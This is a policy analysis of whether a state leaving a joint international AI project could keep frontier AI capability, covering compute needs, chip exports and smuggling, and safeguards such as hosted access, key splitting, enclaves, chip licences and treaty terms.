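Britain, China and Israel could not build a bomb until they had made their own fissile material. A state that left a joint AI project would similarly need compute, since a copied model cannot run without chips. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepts this similarity because both technologies depend on finite physical inputs that few actors have, but it judges the differences more significant. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, because chips spread despite tight controls, the companies that dominate their production will eventually lose that position, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

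To judge between these views, we first need to know how many chips a departing state would want, which depends on whether it plans to run a model or train one.

### How many chips a state would need

Inference takes about $2N$ FLOP per token, where $N$ counts only the weights that are active for that token. It also takes enough memory to hold all the weights, because any of them may become active for the next token. Consider a model of 1.05 terabytes, or slightly more than a trillion weights at one byte each. AI servers usually contain eight chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, lists one type of chip with 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so a server of that type has

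$$8 \times 141 = 1{,}128 \text{ gigabytes}$$

The weights would just fit, but only 78 gigabytes would remain for running the model, so the state would want two servers. A newer type in the same list has 288 gigabytes per chip, and one server of those would be enough. Nvidia's H200, a 141-gigabyte chip, costs around $27,000, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The sixteen chips in two servers would cost about $430,000 and draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens.

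The two servers could run more than one agent, since agents can share the same weights. But each agent needs its own memory to hold what it has read and written so far. If that takes 10 gigabytes, which is only a guess, the servers have room for about 120 agents at once. These chips can read their whole memory about 34 times a second, so each agent could write about 34 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads. If 32 billion weights were active for each token, the arithmetic would use less than 1% of the chips' rated speed, so the state would reach the limit of its memory long before the limit of its processing speed.

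For 10,000 agents, the state would need 84 such pairs of servers, or 1,344 chips, costing about $36 million. It could cut the number of chips by up to nearly half by spreading each copy of the weights over more chips. Most governments could afford the $36 million, but they would find it harder to buy 1,344 restricted chips unnoticed than to buy sixteen.

Training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, which is on another scale. Take a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the most that Forethought's draft treaty would let a member do on its own without approval. Suppose a chip sustains $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, about 30% of an H200's rated speed. To finish a run of that size in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the state would need

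$$\frac{10^{27}}{6 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 193{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

which would cost about $5 billion. The sixteen chips that can run the trillion-weight model would take some 3,300 years.

Limits on compute can therefore keep a state from training a frontier model while doing almost nothing to stop it running one. Fissile material matters mainly at one threshold, the amount needed for a bomb. A state with half that amount has no bomb, and a state with enough for one already has most of what it wants, so a control that lets 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium through has failed. A control on chips can let thousands through and still limit how many agents a state runs or how large a model it trains. AI Frontiers similarly describes the strategic value of AI as continuous and that of a bomb as all-or-nothing. It rightly counts this difference against the nuclear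 comparison, but the difference also means that compute controls can do some good even if some chips get through.

### Compute and fissile material side by side

The table compares the two inputs on the properties that affect denial.

| Property | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | Few states produce it, but many companies make the equipment | One to three companies at many steps of the supply chain |
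| Ease of detection | Production plants are hard to hide, finished material is easy to hide | Large clusters are hard to hide, a few servers are easy to hide |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, a weapon destroys it | No, the same chips run again at once |
| Useful lifetime | Thousands of years for plutonium-239 | A few years before newer chips make them poor value |
| Civilian demand | Very little at weapons grade | Very large, for the same chips |
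| Minimum quantity | About 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Enough memory for one copy, but no fixed amount for training |
| Remote access | None, since a state must have the material | Anyone can rent chips in another country |
| Do better methods shrink the amount needed? | Slightly, since physics sets a floor | Yes, several-fold each year for a given level of capability |

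The best argument for treating compute as a gate is that very few companies can make advanced chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The junior nuclear partners made their own fissile material, whereas a small or middle-sized state that left an AI project could not expect to make its own leading chips.

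But such a state could buy chips much more easily than plutonium. Klyman and Piliero point out that states can distinguish fairly sharply between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. US nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries rely on this distinction. AI chips can't be separated in the same way, because the same chips can design a drug or look for vulnerabilities in a neighbour's power grid. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. If the remaining members stopped supplying chips to a former partner, its hospitals and banks would lose access too, and the members' own exporters would lose sales.

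Renting compute also weakens denial. A departing state with the weights could send them to a data centre in a country outside the project and use the model over the internet. It would have to trust the host with the weights, and the host could end the contract. Abecassis and colleagues advise a joint project to avoid computing sites that are in non-member states or owned by foreigners, for much the same reason. A state that needed only a few servers could keep them at home.

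Outsiders would struggle to find those servers. Even large systems are hard to count when a government says little about them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its total for Chinese AI computing as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and information on Chinese infrastructure is generally poor.

### Who has the chips

Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. In their November 2025 memo, Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of compute at about 75% and China's at about 15%. They reported 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined as of October. These figures come from data on known AI supercomputers, so they leave out most of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip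 Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Newer estimates cover more chips but give similar results. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to work out where chips went. It finds that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of AI compute and China about 10%, including chips it makes itself. By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing time they rent abroad. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

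This pattern would give the United States most of the power to deny compute to others. A joint project without the United States would have much less. If a member left, the others could refuse to share their own chips, but they couldn't stop it from buying more from Nvidia without Washington's help. The project itself could also lose access to chips if it fell out with Washington.

China is the best test of whether a rich country can escape such a position by making its own chips, and so far it hasn't. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's, so together they would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, also expected about 4% for 2026, on assumptions it considered generous to Huawei.

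The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor that supplies it with data. Huawei used much of its stockpile of foreign memory in its 2025 chips, and Epoch's model projects that it will use up the rest in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11%. A breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing would invalidate these forecasts. But AI Frontiers' argument that the present dominance is temporary looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least for the rest of the decade. A single departing member would presumably do worse than China, which has a large chip industry and has spent years trying to end its reliance on foreign suppliers.

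### Whether suppliers can withhold chips

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction twice in a year. The United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's H200, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow them. A rule in January 2026 then replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Fox Business, the government would take a 25% fee, China could receive no more than half the number of chips sold in the United States, and buyers could not use the chips for military purposes. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock.

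American companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868. These figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, as reported in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The approved orders listed in the article still had the status "not shipped".

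Much of the delay came from China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that approved buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted to support domestic chipmakers and reportedly feared that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Some larger deliveries seem to have followed. RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in one quarter from licensed sales to China and has since stopped shipping H200s there. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved.

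The US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again in November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chinese companies now need an American licence when a foreign manufacturer makes advanced chips for them. The rules also restrict their use of advanced chips in data centres outside China, previously a common way round the export controls. Samsung and TSMC reportedly halted some shipments while waiting for licences, and Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

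The remaining members of a joint project could learn from this that whoever controls chips can quickly cut off rented ones, even across borders, if data centre owners obey. But a government under commercial pressure may also reopen chip sales within a few years. This is less likely with plutonium because hardly any companies earn money from it.

### What smugglers get through

Chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

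Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second starts from the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Neither is precise, because no one knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. Its combined 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose method Epoch AI partly adopted, had put the figure for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, also with a very wide range.

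Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

Many of the known cases involved enough chips for a state that only wanted to run a model. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year, usually hidden inside bigger contracts. If those chips had 141 gigabytes each, they could hold three copies of the trillion-weight model, with memory left over to run them. Another company, Hao Global, diverted 1,776 H100s that, according to a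 plea deal, probably reached China. H100s have less memory than H200s, but 1,776 of them are still enough to run several thousand agents.

In the largest alleged scheme, employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could do $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 137 days. But smuggled chips go to many buyers in different cities, and a training run needs its chips in one place with fast connections between them. Smuggled chips have probably helped China much more with inference and mid-sized training runs than with frontier training.

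China is also unusual in having a huge market and dealers who can sell smuggled chips without breaking Chinese law. A small state might find fewer dealers, but it would need fewer chips, and as a recent ally it might have bought them legally for years before anyone thought of stopping it.

### How better methods erode the barrier

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves when researchers find better data, architectures or training methods. If the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the requirement after $t$ years is

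$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

where $C_0$ is what the first developer needed. Everything depends on $g$, and researchers disagree widely about it. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated about 3 from language models of the previous decade. In December 2025 Epoch AI put it at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, estimated 16 to 60 for catching up, meaning how quickly the cost falls once somebody has already reached a level.

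The table applies these rates to the 193,000 chips that a $10^{27}$ FLOP run would need for 100 days.

| Annual improvement | Chips needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 64,000 | 21,000 |
| 6× | 32,000 | 5,400 |
| 16× | 12,000 | 750 |
| 60× | 3,200 | 54 |

Limits on chips would hold back most states for several years at the lowest rate, but would hardly matter after two years at the highest, because a university could buy the 54 chips needed by then.

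Two models already mentioned give a rough check. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, had 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a sixth as much. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. The true rate must have been higher, since V3 was also clearly the better model, but this comparison can't show by how much.

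MIRI's catch-up figures may overstate how quickly a departing state could match the project's last model. Followers catch up partly through other developers' publications and model outputs, so the state's rate would fall if those developers became more secretive. The two higher rates also look less plausible over several years than over one, because the easiest savings come first.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in 2023 why falling compute requirements don't necessarily help followers overtake leaders. Better methods let more developers reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and they let everyone do more with the compute they already have (the performance effect). Suppose a project has 100 times as much compute as a former member. If a new method makes all compute ten times as productive and both use it, the former member can train models that once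 needed ten times its chips, but the project still has 100 times as much compute. Leaders will also tend to find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and may have time to prepare before others reach them.

The access effect would matter more for goals that require a fixed level of capability. A state that wants to find flaws in ordinary software needs only a model good enough for its attacks to work, even if the leader's model is better, though the leader might meanwhile use its model to repair the software. In competitions where the stronger side wins, the state would be no closer to the leader than before.

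Some algorithmic improvements may even favour whoever has more chips. Ho and colleagues' work implied that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested well-known methods one at a time in small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding estimates for methods they hadn't tested. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and that advantage grew with compute. A small developer therefore gained much less than the 22,000-fold figure suggests. But this finding is mostly about one change that every developer made years ago, so it's unclear whether future methods will favour large developers as much.

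Belfield acknowledges that his case for controlling compute depends on these trends. He assumes that more compute will continue to produce better models, and says his proposals would be much less worthwhile if that stopped being true, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers could train a model across many separate sites. Plutonium offers no real parallel because, although weapons designers learned to use less of it, a state will never be able to build a bomb with a thousandth of a significant quantity.

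Meanwhile, the leaders keep adding hardware. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a project's compute grew at that rate and a state left and bought no more chips, the ratio of the state's compute to the project's would fall to a sixteenth of its starting value in three years. The state would fall behind even faster at running agents. The world's capacity for that work grew 4.6 times in a year by Epoch AI's measure, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The state's chips could still run the old model as well as they did on the day it left.

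### Project chips on a departing member's soil

A departing state may not need to buy or smuggle anything if the project has already put a data centre on its territory. Under Forethought's plan, the eight founders other than the United States would host half the project's compute, or about 6% each if shared equally. If the whole project had a million H100-equivalents, a departing founder's police could seize 62,500 of them. If those chips were H200s, then under the assumptions used above they could run more than 400,000 agents, or complete a $10^{27}$ FLOP training run in about ten months.

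The project would own the chips but could do little to recover them if the state's police were guarding the building. Unless the project could disable the chips remotely, its remaining members would have to persuade the state to return them. Returning chips is much more like returning plutonium than returning a file of weights, because inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers, and a state that returns a chip no longer has it.

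Ukraine shows that a state may give up even very valuable equipment on its soil. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996 in exchange for security assurances, money and reactor fuel. It had strong reasons to agree, since the warheads were hard for it to use and expensive to maintain. Seized chips, however, would be immediately useful to any state that had a model to run on them and staff who could operate the site.

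The remaining members would still have some leverage, because they could refuse to supply the spare parts, software updates and replacement chips that large clusters need. Meta's Llama 3 training run had an interruption every few hours. A seized cluster would probably become too unreliable for very large training runs well before it became too unreliable for inference, because an operator can run a model on a few servers and move the work when one breaks.

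The other members could also keep the chips that the departing state had helped pay for elsewhere. A founder that helped finance the whole project would have most of its investment in other countries, much of it in the United States, and would lose access to those chips on leaving. For a small member, that loss might exceed the value of the data centre at home. Both sides would then have something to trade, and an exit agreement might let the state buy the local chips at a discount or return them in exchange for its share of the money.

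The model weights on the machines when the state took them would matter more than the machines' price. If the site had been running the project's model, the state would get both the weights and the hardware to use them, and it could keep any copies it had made even if it later returned the chips. If the site had held only encrypted or partial weights, the state would have a large cluster but would need another model, and it could download an open-weight one the same day.

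## Ways to stop know-how leaving with a member

Most safeguards have to be in place early. If a state seizes a project data centre, whether it can read the weights there depends on how the project set up the site, probably years before anyone thought of leaving. Once a member has readable weights on its own disk, later encryption can't lock that copy, and moving an engineer to another team doesn't erase what she learned on the first one. After a member leaves, the others can still close accounts, change keys and withhold new work, but only if the project kept control of the servers and keys.

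### Hosted access

Under hosted access, members send queries to a model that runs on the project's machines, and receive only the answers. This protects the weights and most of the recipe. The host can end a member's access in seconds by canceling that member's credentials.

A commercial dispute in 2026 shows how such a cutoff can happen. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a tool that lets programmers use AI models from several companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November, and would give it no new models before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due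 to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, trained its own models on OpenAI's outputs.

When the deadline came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that added its most capable models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. We therefore can't tell whether the threat won OpenAI better terms or OpenAI simply wanted to keep the business.

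OpenAI could make the threat because its contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. A joint project would need a similar clause for members that announce their withdrawal or break the rules. OpenAI also chose to give the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. Notice is fair to users, but it gives a departing member time to save the model's answers for distillation. At the rate Anthropic alleged for accounts connected with Alibaba, a member could collect almost 49 million exchanges in 76 days, more than enough for the later stages of training its own model. A project could cap queries during the notice period, but a member that planned its exit in secret would have started collecting earlier.

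A cutoff also hurts less when the customer has other suppliers. According to Engadget, Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models served only 5% of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind its own models on Cursor. A joint project far ahead of everyone else would have more leverage than OpenAI had.

Members may dislike relying on a host that can cut off their access. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. A host can also read what its users send, unless the system prevents it, and few defence ministries would want to send their plans to a data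 centre in another country.

### Weights sent to a licensed body

Besides central hosting, Belfield sets out a second option, in which the project would send the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each member country. That organization could adapt the model for local uses and sell access to it. Users would get faster responses, and no foreign host could switch the model off. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, with international inspectors watching for diversion. Inspectors of AI sites would watch for copying and for fine-tuning that gave the model dangerous abilities.

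The comparison overlooks that a state that diverts low-enriched uranium must still enrich it further to make a bomb, which takes time and industrial facilities, while one that diverts the weights already has the finished model. The licensed body would also be subject to its host country's law, so if that country withdrew, its government could expel the inspectors and order the body to hand over the weights. The licence would deter a private company from leaking the weights but would do little to stop the government responsible for enforcing it from taking them.

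### Splitting the key

In a third arrangement, members hold the weights jointly, so that no one can open them alone. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and distributing parts among the nine founders so that at least two-thirds of them must act together to unlock the weights. The standard tool for this is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979.

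Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. We choose a random slope, say 3, and draw the line $y = 7 + 3x$. Each person gets one point on the line, either (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to $x = 0$, where its height is 7. A person with only one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can cross the vertical axis at any height.

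For nine founders and a threshold of six, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5 \pmod p$$

Here $s$ is the secret, and "mod $p$" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime $p$, so the shares give no hint of the secret's size. The founders receive $f(1)$ to $f(9)$. Six points determine the curve, and therefore $s$, while five points fit every possible $s$ equally well. The project could encrypt the terabyte of weights with an ordinary 32-byte key and split only the key.

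Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine shares, so it could not open the file without five other founders. Any four founders could prevent the file from being opened.

A single departing founder couldn't open the file either, but if four founders left and kept their shares, the remaining five could no longer unlock their own model. The remaining members should therefore issue new shares after each departure, which they can do without reassembling the key. In the small example, suppose the third person leaves. The other two add $5x$ to the line, so their points become (1, 15) and (2, 23), which still give 7. The old point (3, 16) is no longer on the line, and combining it with (1, 15) gives 14.5 instead of 7.

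The old shares would still work with each other, so the remaining founders must also delete theirs. Nobody can prove that they have, but only four of the eight need to, because at most five old shares would then survive, including the departing member's, and six are needed to unlock the file. The threshold could stay at six, since two-thirds of eight rounds up to six. Forethought's draft includes none of these steps. If the departing member had copied the whole key during an earlier unlocking, new shares wouldn't help. The project would have to re-encrypt the file under a new key and hope that the member had no copy of the old version.

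These measures protect weights only in storage. To run the model, chips have to multiply the actual numbers, so some machine must decrypt them. Once the founders consent to decryption, whoever controls the building that houses the machine may be able to copy the weights. If the model serves users around the clock, some machine always holds decrypted weights.

Cryptographers can calculate with data that stays split among several computers, but their methods are slow. In 2023 researchers reported that their system, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion weights. Even if it were a thousand times faster, it would take 0.3 seconds per token, for a model less than a hundredth the size of the trillion-weight model discussed earlier.

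A cheaper variant would let members run most of the model themselves but keep one layer at a central site, which they would need for every token. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention this idea as speculative, since it works only if the missing layer is very hard to reproduce. A member that recorded enough of the layer's inputs and outputs could probably train a replacement.

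### Enclaves

Secure enclaves are meant to protect the weights while the model is running. An enclave is a protected area in a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. Each chip holds a private key, put there by the manufacturer, and uses it to sign a statement of exactly what software it is running. The project's server checks the statement and, if the software is on an approved list, sends the key that decrypts the weights. The weights are readable only inside the enclave. The same method can hide a member's queries from the host, so enclaves could make hosted access more acceptable to a cautious ministry.

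Enclaves are much weaker when a hostile state has the chips. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that attackers are well-resourced governments, point out that Nvidia didn't design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips hadn't been tested enough in the real world for anyone to be confident they were secure. In 2024 Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, too few for a large model. The company has since extended it to groups of chips, but the physical weakness is harder to fix. In October 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the enclaves of leading processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.

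*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects to calling a chip "tamper-proof" without specifying the attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack software, and existing techniques could in principle stop those attacks. Physical attacks become realistic for well-funded groups in places where the authorities don't interfere. A departing state would be in a stronger position than either, because it would itself be the authority and could practise on thousands of identical chips.

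Researchers have proposed sturdier hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip, with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. Weights would leave the device only in encrypted form, and perhaps only certain other devices could read them. Members would have to be able to inspect the whole design, and it would have to withstand attacks by states. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In some designs, the enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. But even with a very good enclosure, an attacker who extracts the weights from one chip or group of chips doesn't need to break into the rest.

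### Chip licences and kill switches

Limits on the use of chips don't fail all at once in this way. If a state has to modify each chip physically, defeating the lock on one of them gives it one chip. (A flaw in software that all the chips share could still unlock them together.)

A chip licence works like a prepaid phone card. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, the chip may perform a fixed amount of calculation, counted in FLOP, and then stops or slows down severely until an outside authority renews its licence. The renewal could arrive over a network or on a physical device. Suppose the project gives each chip enough for 30 days of training at the speed assumed earlier:

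$$6 \times 10^{14} \times 2.59 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

A state that seized 62,500 chips just after a renewal could do about $10^{26}$ FLOP before the chips stopped working. That is a tenth of Forethought's limit for unapproved runs.

The same licence would barely restrict inference. The sixteen chips that ran about 120 agents in the earlier example did so little arithmetic that each would take roughly three years to use up its allowance. Agents that read long documents would use it faster. To stop a former member from running a model, a licence would also have to expire on a date, which requires a clock that the chip's new owner can't turn back.

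If a kill switch stops the chips when they receive a signal, a state can cut the cable before the signal arrives. If the chips instead need regular permission to keep running, cutting the cable doesn't help, but a fault at the licensing centre could halt every data centre in the project. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into each chip, so that defeating one wouldn't free the chip. An earlier design by the same team relied on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The firmware design would be quicker to introduce but easier to attack physically. The newer design would protect only future generations of chips.

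Forethought would give every founder's leaders access to kill switches but doesn't say whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, a founder about to be expelled might shut down everyone else's compute, so the project would have to revoke that founder's access before telling it about the decision.

The Chip Security Act, among the measures closest to becoming law in the United States, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are but would not disable them. In November 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill but not yet law, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable, while Representative Bill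 Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Tracking chips helps against smuggling, but it would add little if a project data centre were seized, because everyone would already know where it was. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. That is closer to what a joint project would need, though a project could also include the requirement in its first chip order without waiting for Congress.

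### Compartments and limits on staff

Engineers remember what they learned even if a project can lock its chips. To protect the recipe, the project can divide its staff into compartments, so that the people who select data don't learn how the reinforcement learning works, and few people see the whole. A departing member's engineers would then know only parts of the recipe. Compartments fail if the member has people in enough of them, because those people can combine what they know after they return home. Compartments also can't exclude the senior people who need an overview. Klaus Fuchs worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos and could describe the whole bomb.

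Compartments can also slow the work considerably. The physicist Richard Feynman ran a group of young army recruits doing calculations at Los Alamos. He recalled that they solved three problems in nine months while nobody was allowed to tell them what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They were working nine times as fast, although Feynman credited part of the gain to better methods the recruits then invented. In a large training run, one cause can produce faults in several places, as happened with GPT-4.5, and engineers who couldn't see each other's work might take much longer to trace the faults to that cause.

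Securing a project against states brings other burdens. Belfield describes government sites where staff have their finances and private lives vetted, need permission to attend conferences abroad, leave their phones outside and work in cramped rooms without windows. Some sites exclude people born in certain countries. He expects such rules to severely affect hiring, retention and the speed of research. A project with nine founding nations could hardly exclude foreigners. It might limit its most sensitive teams to a few nationalities, but the other nations would resent this.

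China has reportedly gone further and restricted travel. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and described official guidance and company practice, not a published law. A state can restrict its own citizens' travel because it controls their passports, but a joint project of democracies couldn't stop a Dutch or Korean engineer from going home.

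Employment contracts can at least delay the use of what people know. Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they leave, while continuing to pay them. Their knowledge goes out of date while they wait, and a year is a long time when the best open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months. But a government that wanted its engineers to start work at once could refuse to enforce the contract. The remaining members might do better to offer the departing state's best engineers permanent jobs and residence before they leave.

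### Secrecy law

The strictest American secrecy rules concern nuclear weapons. The law that ended most wartime cooperation with Britain in 1946 also created a category called "restricted data", which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who passes on restricted data with reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens.

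Zhang and Henderson think the existing law might already cover model weights from which people could extract nuclear secrets. For a hosted model, it might cover only the outputs, because the provider can filter those. But most of a training recipe has nothing to do with bombs, so protecting it the same way would take new legislation. One advantage of such a law over a confidentiality contract is that it would cover an engineer's idea before anyone had written it down.

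The law would have much less effect after a breakup. Each member would have to pass and enforce its own version, and a departing state could repeal it or not prosecute. The law also couldn't stop outsiders from finding the same methods, as DeepSeek did within months of OpenAI's o1. The nuclear version has had trouble with independent discovery even inside the United States. In the *Progressive* case, the government won a temporary order but gave up after a newspaper printed similar material. Belfield adds that secrecy can hide mistakes from people who would correct them, and partly blames it for American fears of bomber and missile gaps with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

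### Ownership and treaty terms

A treaty can settle who owns the models and methods and what a departing member may do with them. Forethought would have the project own them but doesn't say whether members would keep any right to use them after leaving.

The treaty for ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, gives a departing member a legal right to keep using much of what it learned. Its parties are China, the European Union's atomic energy community, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Any of them except the European host has been able to withdraw since October 2017, when the agreement had been in force for ten years. A state that withdraws still owes its full share of construction costs, and if it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also help pay for dismantling it. But it keeps the rights it has already acquired. Members license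 the inventions they make for the project to each other, irrevocably and free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research, and under the treaty's annex on intellectual property these licences survive a member's departure.

Those terms suit ITER because its members want fusion research to spread. A joint AI project that wanted to limit what a departing member used would need nearly the opposite terms, with a licence that ended on withdrawal and a duty to delete the model. Nobody could verify the deletion, so the treaty would have to rely on penalties for use. The project could hold back a departing member's equity for several years and cancel it if evidence emerged that the state was still running the model. It could also ban products made with the model from the other members' markets, which would deter exporters. Neither penalty would have much effect on secret military use, because evidence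 would be scarce and the state might accept the loss.

### What protection costs in speed and trust

The costs in the table are judgements based on the cases above, since no joint project has tried these measures together.

| Measure | Cost to research speed | Cost to members' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Small for ordinary use, larger for researchers who want to examine or retrain the model | High, because the host can cut off any member |
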